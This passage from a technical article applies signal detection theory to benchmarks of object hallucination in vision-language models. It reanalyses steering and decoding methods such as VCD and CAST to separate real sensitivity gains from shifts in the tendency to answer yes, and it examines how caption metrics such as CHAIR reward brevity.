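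### When the humps differ in width

Even the rise in d' may not be a gain in sensitivity. The formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies equally whether the target is present or absent. But *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in yes/no experiments with people, the evidence often varies more when the target is present. The same could easily hold for images, since a milk carton may fill the frame or show only a corner.

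Let the "absent" hump have its centre at 0 and a width of 1, and let the "present" hump have its centre at μ and a width of σ. For a threshold at k, z(F) = −k and z(H) = (μ − k) / σ. Eliminating k gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

A plot of z(H) against z(F), called a z-ROC plot, is therefore a straight line with slope 1/σ. If the humps are equally wide, the slope is 1 and z(H) − z(F) is the same at every threshold. If the "present" hump is wider, the slope is below 1 and z(H) − z(F) grows as the threshold rises, so a model can get a higher d' merely by becoming more cautious. According to *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, confusing such a shift in caution with a change in sensitivity has led to substantial errors of interpretation in memory research.

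The CAST counts for the popular set give two points on such a plot, and the line through them has a slope of 0.56. If the "present" hump were about 1.8 times as wide as the "absent" one, both points would lie on a single ROC curve, and CAST would have moved only the criterion. For the random set the slope is 0.35, so the "present" hump would have to be nearly three times as wide. That assumption is more extreme, but we can't rule it out from the counts. One operating point before steering and one after always fit many pairs of curves, and often fit a single curve.

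Slopes as low as 0.56 occur in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Jon-Paul Cacioli fitted unequal-width humps to three text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures. Cacioli treated correct answers as the signal and wrong ones as noise, and used the average log-probability of an answer's words as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On one question set at temperature 1, it was 0.63 and 0.57 for the two models trained to follow instructions and 0.78 for the one without that training. Human recognition memory typically gives a slope of around 0.80. The slopes for text models may not carry over to images, because a correct trivia answer is a different kind of signal from an object in a photo, but they make it risky to assume equal widths by default.

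If the slope s is known, a better measure is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

which equals d' when s is 1. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* recommends it on the strength of simulations. With s at 0.56, d_a on the popular set is 2.25 both before and after CAST. But estimating s takes several points on the same curve.

### Tracing the whole curve

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can get those points without asking extra questions. For each POPE question, they calculate the margin m from the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Then, for each threshold from the highest margin to the lowest, they calculate the shares of present and absent objects whose margins lie above it. Each pair of shares is a point on the ROC curve.

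The area under the ROC curve (AUC) requires no assumption about the shape of the margin distributions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen present object has a higher margin than a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 means no sensitivity and 1 means perfect separation. Comparing the curves with and without steering on the same questions shows whether the steered model finds more objects at the same false-alarm rate. If the curves cross, steering has helped at some thresholds and hurt at others, which a single summary number would not show.

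Using every margin is safer than grouping margins into bins. For Mistral, one of Cacioli's models, d_a was between 1.68 and 2.15 with bins of equal width, but between 1.45 and 1.59 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. When a company hides its model's probabilities, an evaluator can instead ask the model for a confidence rating from 1 to 6 and treat each step as a threshold, as psychologists do with people. That gives five points if the model uses the whole scale.

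Varying the strength of steering also produces a series of points. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell a model's fabrications from its correct answers by the activity of its attention heads, and steered along the direction it had learned. They tested InternVL3-8B on 50 present and 50 absent objects. With 96 heads steered, the counts were:

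| Strength | −20 | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 | +15 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 39 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| False yeses | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 37 |

Changing the steering strength from 0 to −10 halved the fabrications without losing any hits, while changing it from −15 to −20 lost six hits without reducing fabrications. These points need not lie on one ROC curve, because each strength alters the model differently. Comparing the margins at −10 with those at 0 would show whether −10 improved the evidence.

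### Does temperature act as a criterion?

Cacioli tested whether temperature moves only the criterion, as changing the rewards does in experiments with people. As temperature increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4, but the AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15.

Raising the temperature changed which answers the models wrote and spread out their log-probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart by this measure. This improvement did not reflect greater knowledge. For example, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B without instruction training fell from 59% to 34% on one question set at high temperatures.

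A yes/no question about an image is simpler, because the question fixes both possible answers. Temperature T divides the margin m by T. This doesn't change the ranking of the images, so the ROC curve stays the same. If the model always gives the more likely answer, its answers stay the same too. If it draws its answer at random, the chance of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)). For a margin of 2, that chance is 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. A higher temperature therefore acts as noise rather than as a criterion, because it moves the chance of a yes toward 50% for clear yeses and clear noes alike, which typically adds errors of both kinds.

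In the same study, a prompt asking for caution barely moved the criterion of the two instruction-trained models but lowered their sensitivity (d_a) by 0.11 to 0.25.

### Small counts and wrong labels

When a hit or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, its z-score is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. In *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, for example, 24 hits out of 24 become 24.5 out of 25. If a model says yes to everything, its two corrected rates are equal and d' is 0, as it should be.

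When errors are rare, the correction makes d' depend on the number of questions. A model with no false alarms on 1,500 absent objects gets a z(F) of −3.40, while a model with none on 50 gets −2.33. That difference alone changes d' by more than 1. Comparisons between strong models therefore need harder questions, or at least the same number of questions for each model.

Sampling error also matters. In the CAST counts, each d' has a standard error of about 0.06. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 0.22 rise in d' on the popular set has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.39, and the 0.39 shift in the criterion has an interval of 0.31 to 0.47. The change in criterion is therefore much better established than the change in d', even before considering doubts about the humps' widths. With only 50 questions of each kind, a similar d' would have a standard error of about 0.32, which is too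 large to rank most of the steering strengths in the table above.

POPE's labels contain errors too, especially for objects it lists as present. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check every photo. Of the objects listed as present, 9.3% were not there and another 13.8% were doubtful, such as a teddy bear labelled "bear". Of those listed as absent, 1.7% were there and another 4.3% were doubtful. When a model correctly answers no about one of the roughly 140 objects wrongly listed as present, the answer is scored as an omission, so some of the 83 omissions that CAST added on the popular set may have been correct answers.

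Correcting the labels changes the estimates for individual models. Averaged over the three sets, Ovis2-8B's criterion falls from +0.28, which is cautious, to +0.02, which is almost neutral. InternVL2.5-26B's criterion falls from −0.23 to −0.62, while its d' rises from 2.57 to 3.41. Neuhaus and Hein found that InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models on F1. But its new d' is slightly higher than the 3.25 of Ovis2-8B, which ranks third, so its low rank reflects its tendency to say yes more than poor sensitivity.

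### Tests with only absent objects

In their circuits study, Liu and colleagues also looked for parts of each network that contribute more when the model fabricates, and turned down their output. On adversarial POPE questions, this cut the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.2-Vision from 18.4% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.6%, a loss the paper describes as minimal. But with equal numbers of present and absent objects, those figures imply that the hit rate fell from 88% to 74%, so omissions more than doubled. The same calculation gives a lower hit rate for all five models in the study.

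POPE at least allows that calculation. To test the method more widely, the researchers used AMBER, a benchmark with questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them, but included only questions whose right answer is "no". Llama-3.2-Vision's fabrications fell by 42% on object questions and 47% on relation questions. The researchers suggest that the same parts of the network cause both kinds of fabrication. However, a general shift toward answering "no" would produce the same result, and without questions whose right answer is "yes", there is no hit rate to distinguish the two explanations.

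In another experiment in the study, the researchers switched off the parts of the network that support correct answers, and four of the five models then said no to every POPE question. Their accuracy fell to 50%, and their fabrication rate fell to zero. If these damaged models also said no to every AMBER question, they would get a perfect score.

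## What steering does to yes/no answers

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the model's logits for a noisy copy of the image. Leng and colleagues designed it to reduce fabrication, but on yes/no questions it can increase fabrication. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested VCD with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word. They ran Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on POPE questions about COCO photos, and the LLaVA models on questions about photos from A-OKVQA and GQA. VCD raised the share of yes answers in all 21 combinations of model and question set. The published accuracies and yes-rates imply that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate also rose in every combination, meaning fewer omissions but more fabrications.

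The effect on accuracy depended on which answer the unsteered model favored. Accuracy rose in seven of nine combinations on COCO, where the unsteered models leaned toward no, and fell in all twelve on A-OKVQA and GQA. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on COCO's random questions, VCD prevented about 130 omissions among 1,500 present objects and added about 85 fabrications among 1,500 absent ones. On GQA's adversarial questions, where the same model already leaned toward yes, VCD prevented about 95 omissions and added about 180 fabrications.

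VCD rests on the premise that noise brings out a model's fabrications, which the subtraction then removes. Yin and colleagues checked this by recording the model's answers to the noisy images alone. On COCO's random questions, it answered yes only 28.2% of the time and was correct 76.7% of the time. These figures imply that it fabricated 1.5% of the absent objects, slightly fewer than with clear images, and missed 45% of the present ones, so the noise mostly hid objects. Subtracting a run that leans toward no lowers the threshold for yes. In one example, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clear photo, then three, two and none as the noise increased. With VCD, it still counted four.

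### Controls that only favour yes

Yin and colleagues built two crude methods to see how much of VCD's gain on COCO could come from simply pushing the model toward yes. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. They compared these with VCD and with self-introspective decoding (SID), a related method that subtracts the output of a run in which the model keeps only the parts of the image that get little attention.

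The forced yes scored higher than VCD in all nine COCO combinations, and the prompt scored higher than SID in eight. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on random questions, accuracy was 86.7% without steering, 89.2% with VCD, 87.2% with SID, 90.2% with the prompt and 90.0% with the forced yes. The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports accuracy and yes-rates but not d' or c, so the last four columns are calculated from those figures.

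| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | No steering | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| COCO random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| COCO random | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% | 2.55 | +0.43 |
| COCO random | Prompt for yes | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 | +0.59 |
| COCO random | Forced yes | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | +0.35 |
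| GQA adversarial | No steering | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| GQA adversarial | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% | 1.75 | −0.29 |
| GQA adversarial | Prompt for yes | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% | 1.76 | −0.22 |
| GQA adversarial | Forced yes | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% | 1.69 | −0.58 |

On GQA, VCD lowered the criterion and left d' almost unchanged. On COCO it lowered both, but the drop in d' may not mean that the model lost sensitivity. Forcing yes on close calls only moves the cut-off on the same evidence, so it can't change how well the model separates present from absent objects. Yet it also lowers the computed d', from 2.75 to 2.67 on COCO and from 1.77 to 1.69 on GQA. This happens when the evidence varies more for present objects than for absent ones. The two COCO points give a z-ROC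 slope of about 0.77, which would make the distribution of evidence for present objects about 1.3 times as wide as the one for absent objects. COCO's popular and adversarial questions give similar slopes, 0.77 and 0.73.

If that line extends to VCD's false-alarm rate of 7.8%, a lower threshold alone would reduce d' to about 2.61. The unequal widths would then explain about half of VCD's fall to 2.46, and the rest would be a real loss. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two points.

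Some comparisons need no assumption about the humps. On A-OKVQA's random questions, the forced yes found 90.3% of present objects and fabricated 12.3% of absent ones, while VCD found 88.8% and fabricated 15.2%. VCD was also worse on both measures on GQA's random questions. Results elsewhere are closer, and on GQA's popular questions VCD did slightly better than a lower threshold probably would have. Across the tests, VCD shows no consistent gain in sensitivity over moving the threshold, and sometimes shows a small loss.

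For the larger LLaVA on GQA's random questions, VCD moved the yes-rate from 45.1% to 49.7%, almost exactly balanced, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.1%. This result does not fit Yin and colleagues' explanation that VCD raises accuracy when it brings the yes-rate closer to balance. Some loss of sensitivity would explain the fall. So would a wider "present" hump, because the most accurate threshold would then no longer give equal numbers of yes and no answers.

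Yin and colleagues conclude that VCD's gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucination. The controls show that a lower threshold can reproduce VCD's totals, but not that it changes the same answers. VCD sets a different threshold for each image, so it may correct some fabrications while creating others. The paper doesn't compare the ROC curves of VCD's margins and the ordinary margins, which would show whether VCD ranks the images better.

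### The original results under random drawing

Leng and colleagues reported that accuracy rose for all three models they tested, by as much as 5.8 points. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the gains came mostly from finding more of the objects that were present, while for InstructBLIP they came from fabricating fewer absent ones. The rates below are for COCO's random questions and follow from the paper's accuracy and recall (another name for the hit rate).

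| Model | Method | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No steering | 72.8% | 6.2% | 2.14 | +0.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 83.3% | 7.8% | 2.38 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-VL | No steering | 72.8% | 3.4% | 2.44 | +0.61 |
| Qwen-VL | VCD | 81.9% | 4.7% | 2.59 | +0.38 |
| InstructBLIP | No steering | 79.2% | 17.8% | 1.74 | +0.06 |
| InstructBLIP | VCD | 79.3% | 10.3% | 2.08 | +0.22 |

Here d' rises for every model. But these models sampled their answers at random, which adds errors of both kinds. VCD raises LLaVA's d' under sampling from 2.14 to 2.38, still well below the 2.75 it gets from greedy decoding without steering.

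VCD removes many of these random errors through its plausibility constraint, which discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that was not in the picture. Sampling from these probabilities would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven, but the constraint removes "yes".

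Applying the constraint without the subtraction raised LLaVA's accuracy on COCO's random questions from 83.6% to 85.4% and its d' from 2.16 to 2.39. Full VCD reached 87.8% accuracy with a d' of 2.37. The constraint alone therefore raised d' as much as full VCD did, and VCD's further 2.4 points of accuracy came with a fall in the criterion from +0.51 to +0.18. On the adversarial questions, the constraint alone was more accurate than VCD, at 81.8% against 81.1%.

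Not every method in this family pushes answers toward yes. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) subtracts a run with a misleading instruction instead of a noisy image. For the smaller LLaVA, its scores are identical to those of the constraint alone on all six COCO and A-OKVQA question sets. Unless someone copied the figures by mistake, the subtraction made no net difference.

In Leng and colleagues' supplementary tests with greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA's recall from 76.3% to 84.6% but lowered its precision, the share of yes answers that are right, from 97.3% to 91.8%. The false-alarm rate therefore rose from 2.1% to 7.6%, almost exactly as in Yin and colleagues' later test. Leng and colleagues presented these results as further evidence that VCD reduces hallucination, because accuracy and F1 both rose.

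They also found that a stricter constraint helped on MME, a benchmark of many kinds of yes/no question about images. Raising the cut-off from a tenth to half of the top word's probability increased the perception score from 1,341 to 1,474. Yin and colleagues report 1,475 for greedy decoding without VCD and 1,390 with VCD added. The stricter VCD probably scored well because it came closer to greedy decoding, since a second answer stays available only if it is at least half as likely as the top one.

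InstructBLIP remains an exception. Removing random slips should normally raise the hit rate as well as reduce fabrications, but VCD cut this model's fabrications by two fifths and left its hit rate at 79%. VCD may have pushed the model toward answering no, which would happen if the model leaned toward yes on noisy images. However, the paper's COCO results for VCD on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions are identical, down to the margins of error, so one set may be a copy of the other. The A-OKVQA results don't have this problem and support the same interpretation. On random questions, VCD reduced false alarms from 24% to 19% while hits rose by about one percentage point. Yin and colleagues did not test InstructBLIP, so their finding about LLaVA and Qwen-VL may not hold for it.

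### Where the lean toward yes comes from

Unbalanced training data may make models too ready to say yes. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, looked for a cause inside the network. The input to LLaVA-1.5 begins with a start marker and a fixed system message, followed by the image and the question. Earlier studies found that these opening tokens often receive more than 70% of a model's attention, although they carry little information. Chan and colleagues set this attention to zero in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and redistributed it to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already received.

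They tested this on POPE and on six sets of paired questions, where the right answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other. Each cell below gives the values before and after the change. The values of d' and c are conversions that account for the share of questions whose right answer is "yes".

| Test | Right answer is yes | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
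| BEAF | 34% | 45% → 33% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 90% → 60% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 86% → 67% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92% → 86% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95% → 75% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| MME | 50% | 42% → 29% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |
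| POPE adversarial | 50% | 58% → 46% | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |
| POPE popular | 50% | 52% → 43% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 2.36 → 2.50 | −0.11 → +0.38 |
| POPE random | 50% | 50% → 42% | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |

The criterion rose in every test, while d' changed by less than 0.2 in all but Winoground, where the unsteered model said yes so often that d' is hard to estimate. (Another table in the paper gives BEAF's unsteered accuracy as 82.4%, which would make the rise in d' there about 0.24.) Accuracy improved where the model had said yes much too often and fell elsewhere. VCD on LLaVA showed the opposite pattern, helping where the model said yes too rarely.

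Chan and colleagues explain the pattern differently. They propose that attention to the system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse impression of its input, which is enough to recognise a landmark in MME but not to tell apart two nearly identical captions. As evidence, they show that their change makes the internal representations of image and text less alike. But if the change made the model use finer detail, d' should have risen on the caption tests, and it didn't. On POPE, the small rises in d' are about what a stricter threshold alone would produce. The points before and after the change give z-ROC slopes between 0.70 and 0.82, close to the 0.73 to 0.77 from Yin and colleagues' forced yes on the same model.

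Their experiments count against the idea that models answer yes simply because they pay too little attention to the image. Moving all of the system tokens' attention to the question reduced the yes-rate on HallusionBench to 39%, compared with 66% when it all went to the image. Doubling the attention to the image left the yes-rate at 88%, and removing the system tokens' attention without redistributing it left the rate at 89%. Moving all of that attention to the question also produced the best accuracy, 58.0%, but always answering "no" would have scored 57.8%.

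The model's lean toward yes or no depends on how researchers run it. On the same COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B found 90% of present objects in Chan and colleagues' tests and 76% in Yin and colleagues'. On the random set, its criterion was near zero in the first study and +0.66 in the second. Different prompts may explain the gap, since adding one sentence to the prompt in Yin and colleagues' tests raised the larger LLaVA's yes-rate by 7 to 10 points on COCO. A method that pushes the model toward yes would therefore look useful in Yin and colleagues' setup and harmful in Chan and colleagues'.

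This also partly explains why the paper on CAST, the attention-head method, has two conflicting baselines for the same model. The baseline in its main results matches the accuracy and F1 that Leng and colleagues published for random sampling to two decimals, so it probably came from their paper rather than a new run.

### Steering against omissions

Zhou set out to correct the opposite fault, omission. The vector derived from frightening scenes raised the number of unsafe buildings that the earthquake model detected from 10 to 28, out of 37. Zhou reports that the steered model flagged 38 buildings in total, so 10 of them must have been false alarms. Steering therefore prevented 18 omissions but added 10 fabrications, raising the false-alarm rate among the other 28 buildings from zero to 36%.

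The criterion fell by 1.515, far too much to be an accident of the correction for zero counts. But d' fell by 0.493, and a single false alarm before steering would have erased that drop. One of Zhou's controls shows how sensitive d' is here. A random vector of the same size produced 12 hits and two false alarms, yet the computed d' fell by 0.60, more than it did with the fear vector, which produced ten false alarms.

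It is fairer to compare steering with lowering the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities. Zhou lowered it until the model flagged 38 buildings, the same number as with steering. The reported d' of 0.53 implies 25 hits and 13 false alarms, against 28 and 10 for the steered model. Zhou argues that steering is therefore the better way to move the criterion. Steering did at least as well here, so the fall in d' does not show that steering damaged the evidence. But its advantage was only three more hits and three fewer false alarms, too few to establish a gain. In the design's favour, Zhou fixed the vector and its strength using emotional scenes before looking at the test buildings.

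The model worked in two stages, first describing the damage in the photos and then choosing a safety grade from the description. Steering only the description produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings caught, and steering only the grading produced 6%. More alarming descriptions alone do not explain the increase, because subtracting the vector also raised the average severity of the damage described, yet the model then flagged no buildings.

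When Zhou replaced the model's descriptions with the dataset's own, the model flagged 23 of the 37 unsafe buildings, still with no false alarms. It caught fewer than the steered model but improved without adding fabrications, as one would expect when the evidence gets better and the threshold stays high.

### Steering compared with training

Dong and colleagues compared shifting a model's criterion for answering yes with training it on correct answers. They wrote 1,880 text-only questions about whether a tool would help in a given situation. A humidifier is a sensible choice in a very dry room but a bad one in a dangerously wet room, so the correct answer depends on the situation as well as what the tool does. A fixed rule scores how much each tool would help. Sensitivity here is how steeply the model's yes-rate rises with that score, and the criterion is the score at which it answers yes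 half the time.

They trained each of four models in two ways on half of the questions. In one, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself steered toward yes. In the other, it learned the correct answers. The table shows results on the remaining half.

| Model | Sensitivity: untrained | After imitating steered copy | After correct answers | Accuracy: untrained | After imitating steered copy | After correct answers |
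|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 59% | 62% | 79% |

Training the four models to imitate their steered copies made them all more likely to say yes, with no significant change in sensitivity (d'). Accuracy rose a little because they had all said yes too rarely before. But for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B, the data could not rule out a meaningful change in sensitivity. These results also come from models trained to imitate steering, not from models steered directly. Dong and colleagues did test direct steering, but they excluded strengths that changed d' by more than 25%, so their tests can't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged in general.

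Training on correct answers raised sensitivity in every model and brought the criterion close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy fell, so the gain depended on the answers being right. The gain did not carry over to other benchmarks, where some models improved and others got worse, and shuffled labels produced changes just as large. The shift in criterion still appeared in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that they scored, while the area under the ROC curve, where they could measure it, stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Accuracy mostly rose where a model had been too cautious and fell where it had been too ready to act.

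What looks like a model's criterion can partly be a preference for the word "yes" or "no". Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant the tool was a good choice. For four of 16 models, most of the apparent caution was a preference for answering "no", whatever it meant. POPE always asks whether an object is in the image, so a model that readily judges objects to be present can score the same as one that favours the word "yes". Questions such as "Is the image free of cars?" would separate the two.

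## Counting fabricated and missing content in captions

A yes/no question specifies which object the answer is about, but when writing a caption, the model chooses what to mention. If it leaves out an object, it may have found little or no evidence of it, as with a "no" answer, or it may have passed over the object as too minor to include. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced what became the standard measure of fabricated objects. They noted that captions are summaries and that people don't generally expect them to describe everything in a scene. They also cited research in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more and others preferred captions with fewer errors.

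A follow-up question can separate some of these causes. If a caption for a fridge photo leaves out the mustard, but the model says yes when someone asks about mustard, it probably had enough evidence and left the mustard out for another reason. (As in any yes/no test, the check needs questions about absent items too.)

Absent objects are harder to count because a caption comes with no list of them, and an evaluator could list almost anything that isn't in the image. Suppose a caption invents one object. If the evaluator lists 76 absent objects, the false-alarm rate F is 1.3% and z(F) is −2.22. If the evaluator lists 10,000, F is 0.01% and z(F) is −3.72. The longer list raises d' by 1.5 for the same caption.

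Researchers therefore use precision and recall, which need no list of absent objects. For a caption, precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, and recall, or coverage, is the share of the image's objects that it mentions (the hit rate H). For any list with P present and A absent objects,

precision = P × H / (P × H + A × F)

Precision therefore depends on the number of objects in the photo as well as on the model. For example, a model might mention 80% of present objects and 2% of absent ones, from a list of 80. In photos with ten of these objects, it names 8 real ones and 1.4 fabricated ones on average, for a precision of 85%. In photos with three, its sensitivity and criterion are the same, but it names 2.4 real ones and 1.5 fabricated ones on average, and precision falls to 61%.

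When precision and recall both rise on the same images, a shift in threshold can't explain it, because a lower threshold raises recall but lowers precision on any ROC curve of the usual bowed shape. Often, though, one rises and the other falls, and precision and recall at a single setting don't show whether the trade was better than moving the threshold would have achieved. For yes/no questions, d' gives at least an estimate of this.

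### Scoring one caption

Rohrbach and colleagues' measure, CHAIR, covers COCO's 80 kinds of object. It searches each caption for these objects, allowing for plurals and synonyms ("player" counts as a person) and for compounds, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in the photo's labels or in the captions that people wrote for it. There are two scores:

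CHAIR_i = fabricated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one fabricated object / all captions

CHAIR_i is one minus precision. Neither score reflects omissions, so researchers often report object recall as well.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 1,004 images for which people listed every visible object, including background such as carpets and floors. Its caption test gives four scores. "CHAIR" and "Hal" correspond to CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s, and "Cover" is coverage. "Cog" is the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of absent objects a model might be expected to fabricate in that scene.

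The F-beta score combines precision and recall into one number:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In this formula, each omission counts β² times as much as each fabrication. An omission therefore counts the same as a fabrication in F1, four times as much in F2, and a quarter as much in F0.5.

Suppose a photo of a kitchen shows eight listed objects: a refrigerator, an oven, a sink, a table, a chair, a bowl, a cup and a banana. The photo has no fork, but a model writes, "A kitchen with a refrigerator and an oven. A bowl and a fork sit on the table."

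- **CHAIR_i:** one of the five objects mentioned is fabricated, so the score is 20% and precision is 80%.
- **CHAIR_s:** the caption contains a fabrication, so it counts as 100%, as it would with five fabrications.
- **Object recall:** the caption mentions four of the eight objects, or 50%.
- **AMBER's coverage:** this is also 50% with the same list, but if annotators had added the floor and a cupboard it would be 40%.
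- **F1:** 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%.

The table compares this caption with two others for the same photo. The short one is "A kitchen with a refrigerator." The long one includes seven of the eight objects, plus five that aren't in the photo.

| Caption | Objects named | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% | 22% | 15% |
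| Medium | 5 | 20% | 100% | 50% | 71% | 62% | 54% |
| Long | 12 | 42% | 100% | 88% | 63% | 70% | 80% |

The short caption is perfect on both CHAIR scores. The medium one scores highest on F0.5 and the long one on F1 and F2, so which caption ranks first depends largely on β.

*Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2025) uses a version of F-beta that replaces one minus precision with the average of CHAIR_s and CHAIR_i. This counts the invented fork twice and lowers the medium caption's score from 62% to 44%.

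### Captions that name very little

Real models benefit from brevity in the same way. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a CHAIR_i of 1.7% for InstructBLIP and 18.4% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged 2.3 words and named 0.8 objects, while LLaVA's averaged 90 words and named 7.6.

CHAIR_s is especially sensitive to how many objects a caption names. If each mention has a 5% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance that a caption contains a fabrication is about 10% with two objects and 40% with ten. In AMBER's original tests, GPT-4V fabricated a smaller share of the objects it named than Qwen-VL did (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its captions contained a fabrication (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered more of each image (67% against 49%).

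Increasing the steering strength has a similar effect. In one sweep in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, raising the strength from the chosen value to the highest one cut CHAIR_s from 21.0% to 6.2%, but CHAIR_i only from 4.8% to 4.2%. Most of the apparent improvement in CHAIR_s came from captions shrinking from 72 to 26 tokens (words or pieces of words), and F1 fell from 74 to 52. At an extreme setting in another test, captions averaged 1.2 tokens, both CHAIR scores were zero, and F1 was 0.2 out of 100.

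In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) describe "risk suppression", in which a model makes fewer unsupported claims by claiming less, without recognizing what is in the image any more accurately. To detect it, they pair CHAIR with object recall, and AMBER's Hal with AMBER's coverage score.

### Controls for length

Length also matters because fabrications tend to come late in a caption. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether an object was fabricated using only its position in the caption. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, position had an area under the ROC curve of 0.832, compared with 0.834 for the best of seven purpose-built detectors. Fabrications may come late because the model infers further objects from those it has already named.

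The simplest way to control for caption length is a fixed token cap, such as the 64- and 128-token caps used in the work on attention-space guidance. A low cap cuts off the end of the caption, where fabrications are most common, so scores under different caps are not comparable. A steered model can still write less than the cap allows.

Another control is to count fabricated mentions per 100 tokens. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* because their method shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions from about 100 tokens to 89. The rate fell from 1.12 to 0.58, and they concluded that shorter captions did not fully explain the lower CHAIR scores. The rate does account for length, but a model can also lower it by naming fewer objects in the same number of words. Recall fell from 80.6% to 72.0%. Combining the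 rate with the caption lengths and CHAIR_i suggests that each caption lost about 0.6 fabricated mentions and 0.7 correct ones. The per-token rate can't show whether a stricter criterion for naming objects would have had the same effect on its own.

Zhai and colleagues' evaluation, CCEval, instead compares captions of similar length that name similar numbers of objects. They had models write detailed captions for 100 images and used GPT-4 to extract the objects and identify fabrications. With captions of about 108 words and eight objects, InstructBLIP's CHAIR_i was 22.3%, up from 1.7%. The images and the checking method also changed, so length may not explain the whole rise. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA now had the lowest rate, at 19.7%. Shikra, which had the highest accuracy of the four models on POPE's yes/no questions, had the highest fabrication rate in captions, at 24.4%.

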